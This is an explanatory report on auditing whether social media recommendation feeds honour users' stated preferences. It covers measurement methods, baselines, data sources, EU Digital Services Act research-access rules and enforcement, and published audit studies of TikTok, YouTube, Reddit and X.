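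These details determine what a tester should count. If the rules cover only the source of the posts, the tester checks whether the user's default feed contains anything from accounts she doesn't follow. If they require newest first, the tester also has to check the time on every post. Either way, the user's choice has to remain in place after she closes the app, and few services allow that now. Hutchinson found that users could make the Following feed their main one only on the desktop versions of X and Threads, though he doesn't mention Meta's changes in the Netherlands.

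### Measuring the outcome

Once a tester knows what should change, they can measure it in six common ways. The arithmetic is simple, as these invented examples show.

| Measure | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Topic share | 12 of 100 videos are about cooking | 12% |
| Relative reduction | Cooking is 12% of one feed and 20% of the comparison feed: (20 − 12) / 20 | 40% |
| Rate of recommendations similar to a rejected video | 6 of 400 recommendations resemble a video the user rejected | 1.5% |
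| Share of posts from followed accounts | 30 of 50 posts come from accounts the user follows | 60% |
| Overlap between two rankings | Two lists of ten posts have six in common | 60% |
| Average rating by the user | She gives five posts 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 out of 5 | 3.2 |

A topic's share of a feed depends on who decides what belongs to the topic, and on whether the tester counts videos or minutes. If 12 of 100 videos are about cooking and last a minute each, while the other 88 last 19 seconds each, cooking makes up 12% of the videos but 30% of the running time.

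Relative reduction lets auditors compare topics of different sizes, but it hides how much the user would notice. A fall from 20% to 12% and a fall from 2% to 1.2% are both reductions of 40%, but the first removes eight videos in every hundred and the second removes less than one. A reader needs the shares before and after as well as the percentage reduction.

The rate of similar recommendations is based on particular videos instead of a named topic, which helps when a user knows what she dislikes but has no word for it. Someone still has to define "similar". If software scores similarity from 0 to 1, a cut-off of 0.8 might yield 6 similar videos among 400 (1.5%), while a cut-off of 0.6 might yield 40 (10%). Neither figure means much until the tester compares it with the rate for an account that rejected nothing, using the same cut-off.

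A feed can have a high share of posts from followed accounts and still leave out most of those accounts. If a user follows 200 accounts and 25 of the 30 posts she sees from them come from one busy newspaper, she has reason to complain. It also helps to measure what share of the followed accounts' posts she saw. If they published 300 posts that day, she saw 10%. The tester also has to decide whether a stranger's post counts as coming from a followed account when a friend reposts it.

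Overlap measures the proportion of items that two feeds share, but the simple version ignores order. A feed of posts A, B, C, D overlaps completely with one of D, C, B, A, although the order is reversed. One remedy is to average the overlap for the first post, the first two, the first three and all four. Here those values are 0, 0, 67% and 100%, which average 42%. Overlap also doesn't measure which feed is better. Low overlap after a user presses "Not interested" on a cooking post could mean that the cooking posts went away, or that they stayed and everything else changed.

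Ratings are the only one of the six measures based on the user's opinion of the result, but they can miss a broken promise. A feed rated 5, 5, 1 and 1 has the same average as a feed of four 3s, but if the two 1s went to cooking videos she had already rejected, the system ignored her request in the first feed. The average can also rise because she enjoyed videos she had asked not to see, in which case it measures her satisfaction rather than whether the system did as she asked.

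### Choosing the comparison

Whether a "Not interested" button appears to work depends on the comparison. Suppose a user presses it on cooking videos, and 12% of the videos in her feed are still about cooking. If a new account gets 5%, and an account with the same history that never pressed the button gets 20%, she sees more than twice as much cooking as a new user but 40% less than she would have seen without pressing it.

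A fresh account is the natural baseline for a reset, which is supposed to return the feed to what the platform serves someone it has almost no data on. It is a poor baseline for "Not interested" because it lacks whatever made cooking videos common in the user's feed. The button could cut her cooking videos by half and still leave her with more than a new user gets. A new account's feed also changes quickly as the system learns, so the comparison depends on how many minutes old the account is.

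For a single button, the best baseline is usually an identical account that never presses it, as in the TikTok tests by Kaplan and colleagues. Both accounts run at the same time, so a sudden fashion for baking affects them equally. The baseline account should skip the cooking videos, because watching them may cause a later difference between the feeds. To allow for chance, a tester needs several accounts of each kind and a statistical test. Real users have no identical account to compare with. The baseline account's feed is also shaped by engagement, so a feed can improve on it and still not be what the user wants.

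A chronological feed of followed accounts doesn't use predictions, so it is a good check on whether follows count. But it leaves out posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, including ones she might have enjoyed, and such posts are much of what TikTok and YouTube offer. It therefore can't show how "Not interested" should have changed recommendations from those accounts. It also gives the most space to whoever posts most. If a news outlet posts 50 times a day and a friend posts once a week, the feed contains 350 posts from the outlet for every one from the friend, though the user never said she wanted that ratio.

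In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) propose a baseline that contains only what the user has agreed to see. They divide the content available to her into two pools. The first holds posts from her friends, pages she subscribes to and people she follows. The second holds whatever the platform adds, such as ads and suggested posts. The simplest baseline feed is a random draw from the first pool. The platform may still rank posts and add others, but the resulting feed has to stay close to the baseline.

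Their test of closeness is whether an auditor could tell the two feeds apart by the information in them. The auditor invents a user, and the platform produces both feeds for her without revealing how its ranking works. In a stripped-down case, the auditor looks only at the proportion of political posts. Say that 20 of 100 posts are political in the baseline feed and 35 of 100 in the ranked one. The auditor squares the difference and divides it by a measure of how much such a proportion varies by chance:

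(0.35 − 0.20)² / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.141

The limit is 2/100 × 3.84 = 0.077, where 100 is the number of posts in each feed and 3.84 is the standard statistical cut-off for a false alarm rate of 5%. The auditor repeats the calculation with 0.35 × 0.65 as the denominator, which gives 0.099. The platform fails if either result is above the limit, and here both are. A ranked feed with 12 to 31 political posts would have passed.

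This baseline allows for differences between users and doesn't need an official definition of good content or any real person's data. But the platform has to cooperate, since it must run its system on invented users and supply the baseline. The test is also easier to pass with short feeds. With 20 posts in each, the limit rises to 0.384, and the same proportions of political posts would pass.

The test has two larger gaps when used to audit stated preferences. First, it compares information and not authors, so in the example a platform could replace every friend's post with a stranger's and still pass, as long as the proportion of politics stayed about right. Second, the baseline includes what the user agreed to see but doesn't account for what she has refused. If she follows a food magazine and then presses "Not interested" on its recipes, they stay in the pool. An auditor could remove them,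 but would first have to decide whether she was rejecting those recipes, the magazine or cooking in general.

Cen and colleagues acknowledge another limitation: the baseline for someone who follows conspiracy theorists will include conspiracy theories. They recommend using other rules alongside theirs. Their method adapts an earlier one by Cen and Shah. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) criticised the earlier method for protecting an imaginary "most gullible" user, who may be more impressionable than any real person, so the audit would raise too many false alarms. An auditor can set a lower false alarm rate, but the audit then misses larger departures from the baseline. At a rate of 1% instead of 5%, the feed in the example could contain up to 34 political posts and still pass.

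## Getting the data, and the limits on it

To calculate a topic share or an overlap between feeds, a tester needs a record of which items the platform showed an account, in what order, and what the account had told the platform by then. A few lines of an ideal record might look like this:

| Time | Place in feed | Video | What the user did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | 31 | Man making carbonara | Pressed "Not interested" |
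| 20:14:12 | 32 | Football highlights | Watched to the end |
| 20:14:50 | 33 | Bread baking | Skipped after two seconds |

The record needs to include the bread video even though she skipped it. If it contained only the videos she chose to watch, a tester couldn't tell whether TikTok had shown her less cooking or she had scrolled past more of it. Platforms log much of this data for their own use. Outsiders can reconstruct it from accounts they run or from volunteers' screens and files, and since October 2025 they can also apply for it under EU law.

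### Research interfaces give posts, not feeds

Several platforms let researchers search their public content. The Meta Content Library covers public posts on Meta's apps and includes their view counts. TikTok's Research API, which researchers query from their own programs, returns public videos with their descriptions and counts of views, likes and comments. X sells access to posts through a similar API.

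These services mostly don't reveal who saw a post, where it appeared in that person's feed or what the person had asked for beforehand, and total view counts can't replace this information. Suppose cooking videos get 2,000,000 views a day, and one viewer in a hundred has pressed "Not interested" on cooking. If those people watched as much cooking as everyone else and the button then removed all of it, the total would fall by only 1%, to 1,980,000, and an ordinary weekend could easily change it by more than that.

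The interfaces can still supplement a record of someone's feed. They can supply the number of posts published by the accounts she follows, which a tester needs to calculate what share of those posts she saw, and the captions that help sort videos by topic. X's API has also let programs fetch a consenting user's chronological timeline. This timeline is a convenient baseline for testing follows, but it is not the For You feed.

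Researchers had easier access to public posts until August 2024, when Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how such posts spread. The closure was a serious loss for people studying rumours. It mattered less for audits of stated preferences, because CrowdTangle counted reactions and shares and didn't record what any particular person saw.

Twitter's free academic programme let researchers collect up to 10 million posts a month until the company ended free access in 2023. The new basic plan cost $100 a month for 10,000 posts. At that rate, collecting 10 million posts would have taken about 83 years. Plans for large customers reportedly started at $42,000 a month.

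### Automated accounts

An automated test account produces nearly all of the ideal record, because the script that presses the button can also save each item and its position. But the account has no friends or years of history, and it behaves more regularly than any person would.

Platforms try to detect test accounts. They may ask for a phone number, block the account, or treat it differently in ways that are hard for a tester to notice. Bans can also distort comparisons between groups of accounts. Suppose a tester starts with 20 accounts that press "Not interested" and 20 that skip, and the platform bans eight of the first group and two of the second. The 12 remaining accounts in the first group may be the ones that pressed the button least often, which would make it look less effective than it is. Testers should therefore report how many accounts they lost from each group.

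If a platform uses internet addresses to guess users' location or household, 40 accounts run from one office connection may influence each other's feeds. Separate phones and connections reduce this risk, but their cost is one reason these audits tend to be small.

### Browser extensions

A browser extension can record a volunteer's real feed, shaped by years of her own follows and likes. As the page loads, the extension copies each post's identifier, position and time, whether she opens the post or scrolls past it. It can also record when she clicks a control.

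The main gap in data from a laptop browser extension is that it doesn't include what the owner does on her phone. If she presses "Not interested" in TikTok's phone app, her laptop feed may change for a reason the tester can't see. Screen recordings can cover phone apps, but they may also capture her messages and bank notifications.

An extension can also fail without anyone noticing. It finds posts by looking for particular patterns in the page's code, so if the platform changes that code, the extension may start missing, say, all suggested posts. The share of posts from followed accounts would then appear to jump to 100%. Comparing a few screenshots a week with the recorded data would catch this.

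Privacy is harder to solve, because a volunteer who agrees to share her feed also shares posts, such as holiday photos, from friends who haven't agreed. To test whether the feed reflects whom she follows, the extension could discard the photos and the friends' names, then upload only "post from a followed account, position 4".

### Personal data downloads

Under the GDPR, people in the EU can ask a company for a copy of their personal data. The company normally has a month to answer and can take two more months for complex requests. Most platforms also let users download their data with a button. These files were designed to tell users what the company holds about them, so how useful they are for testing varies by platform and can change without notice.

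| Platform | What downloads have typically included | Important gap |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Videos that played, with times | Whether each came from For You, a search or a friend's message |
| YouTube | Videos the user opened | Recommendations she ignored |
| Instagram | Posts and videos she viewed recently | Older viewing |
| X | Ads X showed her | Ordinary posts X showed her |

TikTok's file is the most useful because videos play automatically, so the viewing history is close to a list of what the feed showed. The timestamps also give a rough idea of how long the user watched each video. If one video starts at 20:14:05 and the next at 20:14:45, the user probably watched the first for 40 seconds, unless they put the phone down. YouTube's file doesn't record what the home page showed, so a channel the user rejected could still appear there every day and the file would look the same as if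 the channel had vanished.

A user's data download can cover months before the study began, unlike a browser extension or a new test account. But some of the videos it lists will have disappeared by the time researchers look them up. If people delete political videos more often than cooking videos, the share of political videos among those that remain will be too low.

Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has also required the largest technology companies to let users pass their data continuously to a service they choose. This spares volunteers from repeatedly requesting and uploading files. It doesn't help if the company leaves out recommendations the user didn't watch.

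### Terms of service, bans and lawsuits

Platforms' terms generally forbid fake accounts and automated collection, which much of this work relies on. In the United States, breaking those terms is unlikely to be a crime in itself. *Sandvig v. Barr* was brought by researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination using invented applicants. In 2020 the federal judge in that case found that violating a website's terms does not by itself breach the federal hacking law, and the Supreme Court read the law narrowly in another case the following year. Researchers are more likely to lose their accounts or be sued than to be prosecuted.

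The Ad Observer extension, made by researchers at New York University, copied the political ads that Facebook showed to volunteers. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021, saying that it had to protect privacy under an order from the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the order did not require Facebook to disable the accounts.

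AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, ended its study of Instagram the same summer. About 1,500 volunteers had installed an extension that recorded their feeds. AlgorithmWatch said Facebook had threatened "more formal engagement" if the project continued. Facebook denied threatening to sue, but AlgorithmWatch closed the project and deleted the data because it couldn't afford a lawsuit.

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported on hateful posts, in July 2023. It accused the group of breaching its terms by scraping, or collecting data from web pages with software. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism. X appealed.

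In January 2024, a judge in another Californian case found that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data, a data-collection company, from scraping public pages while logged out. Such victories may do little to help a feed audit, because a personalised feed exists only after someone logs in and accepts the terms.

Since November 2024, X's terms have also set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who views more than a million in a day. A test with 100 accounts that each see 1,000 posts a day would stay far below that limit, but it would still break the ban on automated collection. A university may not want to rely on X choosing not to enforce the ban, and a doctoral student has even more reason to worry.

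### Public data under Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA is meant to give researchers a legal route to platforms' data. It applies only to the very large platforms and search engines that the EU has designated (European Commission, 2025), and only to research into "systemic risks" in the EU. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, minors, and physical and mental well-being (Peers, 2026).

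An applicant would have a stronger case if she studied teenagers who press "Not interested" on extreme dieting videos and keep receiving them than if she studied unwanted cooking videos, which are probably not a systemic risk. Such a risk may stem from the design of a service, including its algorithms, so a control that doesn't work could qualify if the applicant connects it to a listed harm.

Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the platform for public data. According to *Researchers’ access to data, pursuant to Article 40*, a guide from Romania's communications regulator, ANCOM, this includes figures on how many people saw or reacted to content from public pages, groups and public figures, in real time where technically possible. The research interfaces provide much the same data, with the same gap.

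Even if every post in a feed is public, the platform's selection of those posts for one person may not be. Platforms and researchers already disagree about which data count as public, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a September lecture by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute.

### Internal data under Article 40

The records that would answer this audit's question fall under Article 40(4), which covers data that platforms don't publish. The Commission adopted the detailed rules, known as the delegated act, on 2 July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. They took effect on 29 October. The procedure works as follows:

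1. The researcher first checks whether public data would be enough. She can also consult the platform's data catalogue, a published description of the data it holds.
2. She applies through an EU portal, with a separate application for each platform. She can address it to the regulator in the country where the platform is established, or to the one in her own country, which makes an initial assessment and forwards it.
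3. The regulator in the platform's country decides. For Meta, TikTok, YouTube and X, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
4. If it approves the researcher, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and how the platform must provide them.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. The DSA allows only two grounds: that the platform does not have access to the data, or that providing them would seriously endanger the service's security or confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days.
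6. The researcher uses the data for the approved study and publishes her results free of charge. A legal briefing on Mondaq notes that the Irish regulator can end her access if she stops meeting the conditions.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions for access. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, show that they need the data and aren't asking for too much, study systemic risk or attempts to reduce it, and commit to publishing their results. Bruns notes that they don't have to be based in the EU.

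Platforms can suggest how researchers should get access, but the delegated act leaves the decision to the regulator. The options range from an API to a secure environment, where researchers analyse the data without taking them away. Platforms must also document the data and any changes to them, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide by the Croatian regulator HAKOM. Without this, a tester could mistake a new method of counting views for a change in the feed.

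A good request for this audit might cover 10,000 adults who pressed "Not interested" on a dieting video in one month. The researcher would want the time of each press and the videos TikTok showed that person in the two weeks before and after. At 90 videos a day, that comes to 25.2 million rows of sensitive viewing history. She could instead ask TikTok to use a secure environment to calculate each person's daily share of dieting videos, which would leave 280,000 rows and make it easier to argue that she wasn't asking for too much. She would also need the same figures for similar users who didn't press "Not interested".

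### Applications so far

The European Commission reported after a meeting with researchers that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms. A Commission official said at the time that nobody had yet obtained access, but thought the process was improving as guidance and help from other researchers developed (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). According to Bruns, Weller told her audience in mid-September, almost eleven months after the portal opened, that regulators had still approved none.

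In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), a team describes how its application for TikTok data was rejected. The team applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, the period set by the delegated act. The application failed five of the seven conditions. Among other things, the team had not proved its status, explained its commercial independence in enough detail or shown that it could keep the data secure.

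Two members had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on these procedures, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. The objections mostly concern paperwork, which a team can improve and resubmit. But a recommender system can change in four months. X changed the weight of "Not interested" several times in the autumn of 2026, so a researcher who applied in August to study the version then in use might get an answer only after X had replaced it. She would need to ask for historical records as well as current ones.

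### The argument over what counts as data

Even an approved researcher and a platform may mean different things by "data". Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines the word. She examined ten company responses to the draft rules, covering 15 of the 25 services designated at the time, and the catalogues that platforms began publishing in November 2025.

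Amazon and Booking.com wanted the term to cover only raw numerical datasets. That definition would exclude a company's internal description of what "Not interested" is supposed to do, which could show whether the button is meant to reject a video, a creator or a topic. The delegated act's preamble supports a broader reading. Annabell notes that its examples include people's engagement histories, A/B test results and internal documents. The preamble also mentions the content shown to individual users, which auditors need for this audit.

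Meta argued that platforms should not have to create new data, for example by building software to log something they don't already record. This is partly reasonable, because an obligation to build whatever a researcher can imagine would have no clear limit. If TikTok has never labelled videos as dieting content, a researcher can request the list of videos and label them herself. The argument is harder to accept for basic records, such as which posts the feed displayed, since a company could avoid scrutiny by not keeping them.

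X objected to providing any raw data. Summaries are acceptable for testing stated preferences only if the platform calculates them for the right people and dates. An average for all users has the same problem as the public view counts.

Annabell found that Meta's and Google's catalogues mostly link to datasets and interfaces that already existed, while TikTok's lists numerical measures. Zalando, a clothing retailer, published the broadest catalogue, which includes A/B tests. According to Bruns, Weller also considered the catalogues superficial so far. An applicant may therefore have to infer what data a platform records from how its feed works, and then argue that she needs that data.

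### Privacy and security objections

Platforms also told the Commission that their data were highly sensitive, that researchers might handle them carelessly, and that researchers should be accountable for mistakes. Weller replied that the same companies sell data.

The complaint about double standards is fair, but it doesn't resolve the privacy concern. X's paid API provides mostly public posts, and a person's private viewing history is more revealing. Facebook's caution also follows the Cambridge Analytica case, in which a political consultancy used data that an academic had collected through a personality quiz. Facebook estimated that this affected up to 87 million people.

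Removing names is not enough to protect viewing records. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that someone who knew a handful of a person's film ratings and their approximate dates could usually find that person in a supposedly anonymous Netflix dataset. A month of TikTok viewing contains far more clues. This risk is a good reason to keep such data in a secure environment and release only totals, as the delegated act allows, but not to refuse access altogether.

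The security objection is that spammers could exploit detailed knowledge of a ranking system. This could justify withholding the rules that catch spam, but a spammer would gain little from knowing, for example, how many dieting videos a group of users saw in March. X would also have difficulty claiming that its scoring weights are a trade secret, because it has published them.

### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

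The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA. On 5 December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. The decision also covered X's advertising archive and its blue tick.

The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the remedies X agreed to in July 2026. X will screen applications faster, provide public data for free and stop using its terms to forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data. It has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit of them. In June, the national regulators' joint board had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of the audit arrangements. The Commission accepted the plan but clarified several points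 for X to consider.

The promise on scraping should reduce the legal risk for researchers who collect public posts. It helps much less with testing whether X obeys "Not interested", because that usually requires either a view of someone's personalised feed or automated accounts, all of which X could still ban without breaking its promise.

The European Commission has sent Meta and TikTok preliminary findings, which set out its suspicions and give the companies a chance to respond. In October 2025, it said that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok may have made researchers go through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). A tester who uses such data to count a followed account's posts could get the wrong answer even if the feed worked perfectly.

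The European Commission's list of enforcement actions showed no final decision on these findings by 6 November 2026. On 30 November, the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta on reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions, two issues that were part of the same October findings. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, writes that the findings on researchers' access remain unresolved. This is somewhat uncertain, because the Commission also closed two other parts of the investigation that day. *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (EUbusiness, 2026) doesn't identify those parts, and *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) doesn't include researchers' access in its list of continuing matters.

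TikTok settled a separate case about advertising in December 2025, but that settlement did not resolve the findings on researchers' data. The Commission has since imposed larger fines on two shopping platforms, Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million), but as of early November X was the only social network it had fined under the DSA.

Researchers could also try going to court themselves. According to Peers, the EU's courts have not yet clarified whether private parties can enforce the DSA against large platforms. However, judges in Amsterdam did rule on Bits of Freedom's complaint about Meta's feeds.

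### The auditors that platforms hire

Outside auditors can already examine platforms' internal data. Article 37 of the DSA requires each very large platform to pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year. The platform must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and answer their questions. The auditors can inspect internal experiments and live code that academic researchers have never seen.

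The platform chooses the firm that audits it, which creates a conflict of interest. The DSA limits this conflict by barring fees that depend on the result, more than ten consecutive years with the same auditor, and auditors who have recently done other related work for the platform. If the auditors find problems, the platform has a month to explain what it will do about them or why it disagrees.

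The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but can remove confidential information. Platforms published the first round in late 2024. In each report, the auditors give a verdict of positive, positive with comments or negative on each legal duty, and describe the tests behind it. The report doesn't include the records another researcher would need to repeat those tests.

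The auditors also check the platform against the law, which doesn't specify how much pressing "Not interested" should change recommendations. Suppose a platform's terms state only that the button "may influence" recommendations, and internal data show that it reduces recommendations on a rejected topic by 1%. An auditor could reasonably find the terms accurate and give a positive verdict, even though most people who pressed the button would think it was broken.

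## Testing whether follows and likes shape the feed

Researchers can measure the effect of a follow or a like without the platform's help by running automated accounts in pairs. The procedure is much the same on every platform:

1. Create two accounts with the same age, language, location and type of device.
2. Give them the same history, for instance by liking the same recipe videos on both.
3. Have one account send a single kind of signal, such as following three cooks. The other account, its silent twin, scrolls through as many videos and spends as long on each, but follows nobody.
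4. Record every item that each account receives, in order.
5. Sort the items by topic and by author.
6. Compare the two feeds, then repeat with more pairs.

As in tests of "Not interested", the twin has to run at the same time, so that the tester can subtract changes unrelated to the signal. Suppose an account follows three cooks in the week before Christmas, and cooking rises from 8% to 20% of its feed. If cooking also rises from 8% to 14% of the twin's feed, because everyone is baking, the follows explain only half of the increase:

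(20 − 8) − (14 − 8) = 6 percentage points

A tester who ran the twin in January, or compared the account only with its own past, would get the wrong answer.

Even twin accounts run at the same time receive very different feeds. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, ran 11 tests in which neither account reacted to anything, and about two-thirds of the posts differed between the twins. If an account that follows people and its twin differ in 70% of their posts, the follows may have had almost no effect. The six-point gap in the cooking example could also easily be due to chance if each feed contained only 100 videos. Adding pairs would help more than collecting more videos from the same pair, because each video the platform picks depends on what the account did with earlier ones.

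Boeker and Urman also found that an account's location affected its recommendations more than its language setting did. If a tester ran one account from Munich and its twin from Madrid, the differences between their feeds would mostly reflect location rather than follows or likes.

### TikTok in 2021 and 2025

Boeker and Urman collected their data on TikTok's website between late June and mid-August 2021. Each test lasted about 20 sessions, usually of around 90 videos. To test the effect of follows, they had one account follow a random creator in every other session while a matching account only scrolled.

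Following changed the feed more than liking videos or watching them for longer. In one test, three of the four creators who appeared most often in the active account's feed were ones it had not followed. Boeker and Urman suggest that these creators resembled the ones it had followed. If so, TikTok was using each follow as evidence of general preferences, as well as a request for that creator's videos. A tester who counted only videos from followed creators would have missed much of the effect.

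Likes had little effect when the account liked videos at random. They had more effect when it consistently liked certain hashtags, creators or sounds, and the creators and sounds it liked reappeared more often. The paper's abstract ranks likes ahead of watch time, but its concluding results put watch time marginally ahead.

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues reran these tests with updated software in January and February 2025 and got a different ranking (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). Watching videos had the strongest effect, and following accounts had the second strongest. Likes personalised the feed only when the account consistently liked videos on its chosen interests. Even then, the share of videos on those interests fell at first and began to rise only after around 1,000 videos. It eventually overtook the share for an account that expressed the same interests by watching.

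After the tests, Mosnar and colleagues requested the accounts' personal data from TikTok. The viewing histories almost exactly matched what the accounts had done, but most of the files contained none of their likes or follows. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, while those made in the phone app appeared as expected.

This makes the 2025 ranking hard to interpret. If TikTok ignored likes and follows made on its website, the accounts were testing signals that never reached the recommender system. A missing entry in a data file is a good reason to repeat the tests in the app, though it doesn't prove that the recommender system ignored the action. Boeker and Urman also used the website. The effects they measured suggest that follows registered there in 2021, although they don't report checking whether follows appeared in the data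 files.

The result also depended on the measure. Mosnar and colleagues expected a personalised feed to contain less popular videos because it should serve narrower interests. When accounts liked or followed at random, the average popularity of their videos fell by 67%, against 18% for the twins. When accounts watched random videos for longer, it fell by 2%, against 38% for the twins. Likes and follows therefore seemed to affect the feed more than watching did by this measure, but comparing hashtags gave the opposite result. Most of the tests used a single pair of accounts, so chance may explain some of the disagreement.

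### YouTube, Reddit and X in 2024

*Uncovering the Interaction Equation* (Habib, Stoldt and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful comparison across platforms. The researchers ran 80 accounts on each of YouTube, Reddit and X between 25 May and 2 June 2024. They tested searching, opening a post or video, liking it, following its creator and joining a community, though not every action on every platform. Following meant subscribing to a channel on YouTube, and liking meant upvoting on Reddit.

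Every account first liked recipe posts, because YouTube and X show almost nothing to accounts with no history. Each active account then performed one type of action on three topics in turn: the Kansas City Chiefs football team, elections and fitness. The starting topic varied between accounts so that the order would not distort the averages. Between topics, the accounts liked more recipes to dilute the effect of the previous topic. Using each account three times let Habib and colleagues run the test with fewer accounts, each of which needed its own phone number.

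They separately measured changes in the topic's share of the feed and in the share of posts from familiar sources. A familiar source was any account or community the test account had already acted on, including through a like. The table gives the average change in percentage points, minus the change in the control accounts.

| Platform and action | Topic's share | Familiar sources' share |
|---|---|---|
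| YouTube: watch | +17.5 | −1.5 (may be chance) |
| YouTube: like | +21.3 | +4.0 |
| YouTube: subscribe | +4.3 | +3.9 |
| X: like | +2.7 (may be chance) | +2.1 |
| X: follow | +2.6 | +2.8 |
| X: join a community | +0.4 (may be chance) | 0 |
| Reddit: open a post | +4.2 | 0 |
| Reddit: upvote | +3.3 | 0 |
| Reddit: join a community | +21.7 | +24.0 |

A Reddit user who wants more football in her feed can join a football community. On YouTube, liking a few football videos would work better than subscribing to a football channel, at least if she cares about the topic more than the channel. Habib and colleagues attribute this partly to the channels, which covered a wider range of subjects than their names suggested. Searching for a topic had no clear effect on any of the three platforms.

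Follows and joins also affected the order of posts. Habib and colleagues calculated a second score that gives the first post full weight, the second one-half, the third one-third, and so on. By this score, familiar sources gained about 10 points after a follow on X or a subscription on YouTube, far more than they gained in simple share. Some scores in the paper are higher than the published formula can produce, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

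X responded weakly to nearly everything. It may personalise new accounts slowly, and this test lasted only a few days. Following football accounts raised the share of posts from familiar sources by 6.4 percentage points, while following political accounts raised it by 0.7, which could be chance. Habib and colleagues conclude that X was limiting political content. That may have been true for new accounts in mid-2024, but a 2023 experiment with established X users found slightly more political content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

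Habib and colleagues measured the change in football, politics or fitness for active accounts, but the change in cooking for control accounts. If the Chiefs had been in the news that week and football had increased in everyone's feed, subtracting the control accounts' change would not have removed that increase. The silent-twin method is meant to avoid this problem. The problem probably doesn't explain the large differences between actions on the same platform, since all of the actions used the same three topics, but it might explain an effect of two or three points.

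It is also unclear whether one action or five produced these effects, including the 21-point increase in a topic's share of the YouTube feed after likes. Each account repeated its action five times per topic, at 20-minute intervals. One passage of the paper describes the results as the effect of the first action, but another describes measuring the feed after the actions had ended.

### Steering a feed towards a topic

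A tester can also choose a type of content and see how far an account's actions can move its feed towards it. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) designed software to learn which actions do this most efficiently on TikTok. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, gets a score for each and gradually favours those that score higher.

After each action, AutoLike rates the next video from 0 to 1 on how well it fits the chosen topic and, if the tester wants, on how sad it is. The score depends on how close the video comes to the target:

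Score = 1 − distance from the target / √2

Dividing by √2, the largest possible distance, keeps the score between 0 and 1. If the target is a very sad video about mental health, at (1, 1), and the next video rates 0.8 for topic and 0.4 for sadness, the distance is √(0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.63 and the score is about 0.55. Over thousands of videos, the software could learn whether liking, watching, bookmarking, reposting or skipping tends to lead to higher scores.

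Le and colleagues have not yet shown that the software can learn this on TikTok. At about 30 seconds per video, 1,000 videos take more than eight hours, and TikTok interrupted long sessions. In the seven runs that aimed for a target, the software therefore followed a fixed rule of liking videos that fit the target and skipping the rest. These runs show what liking can achieve but not whether another action would work better.

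Each run used a phone and a fresh feed. The account went through at least 100 videos, liking those of a chosen kind, and continued until it had liked four of the last ten. It then scrolled through 50 more without reacting. After about 100 videos, the account that liked pet videos had received three times as many of them as a control account that only scrolled, and the account that liked sports videos had received twice as many. These rates held while the accounts scrolled without liking anything. Liking sad videos regardless of subject made no visible difference, but an account that liked sad videos about mental health received two to three times as many of them as the control.

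TikTok may therefore respond much more readily to a topic than to a mood. A user who likes gentle, cheerful videos on many subjects might get few more of them, because the videos she likes share no subject. But the evidence is thin. Each target had only one account, and Le and colleagues compared them all with the same control account instead of running a separate control alongside each. Their classifier also correctly sorted only 81% of the 126 videos they checked by hand into mental health and everything else.

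### What real users' histories add

Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, mainly used viewing histories donated by 347 TikTok users. They analysed the first 1,000 videos in each of the 220 histories that were long enough, and estimated that TikTok drew on the user's known interests in 30% to 50% of its recommendations.

The researchers had no access to TikTok's reasons for choosing a video, so they looked for connections between each video and the user's earlier activity. They counted a video as personalised if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked, or coming from the same creator as a video the user had watched to the end.

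A little over half of the videos met at least one condition. Some would have done so by chance, because many unrelated videos share a hashtag. To estimate how many, Vombatkere and colleagues randomly shuffled videos between users, and 20% of the shuffled videos still met a condition. Subtracting this from roughly 50% gives the lower figure of 30%. The upper figure includes the chance matches.

The subtraction removes slightly too much, because a video that TikTok did personalise doesn't need luck to count. If p is the share of personalised videos and 20% of the rest match by luck, then:

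p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.5, so p = 0.375

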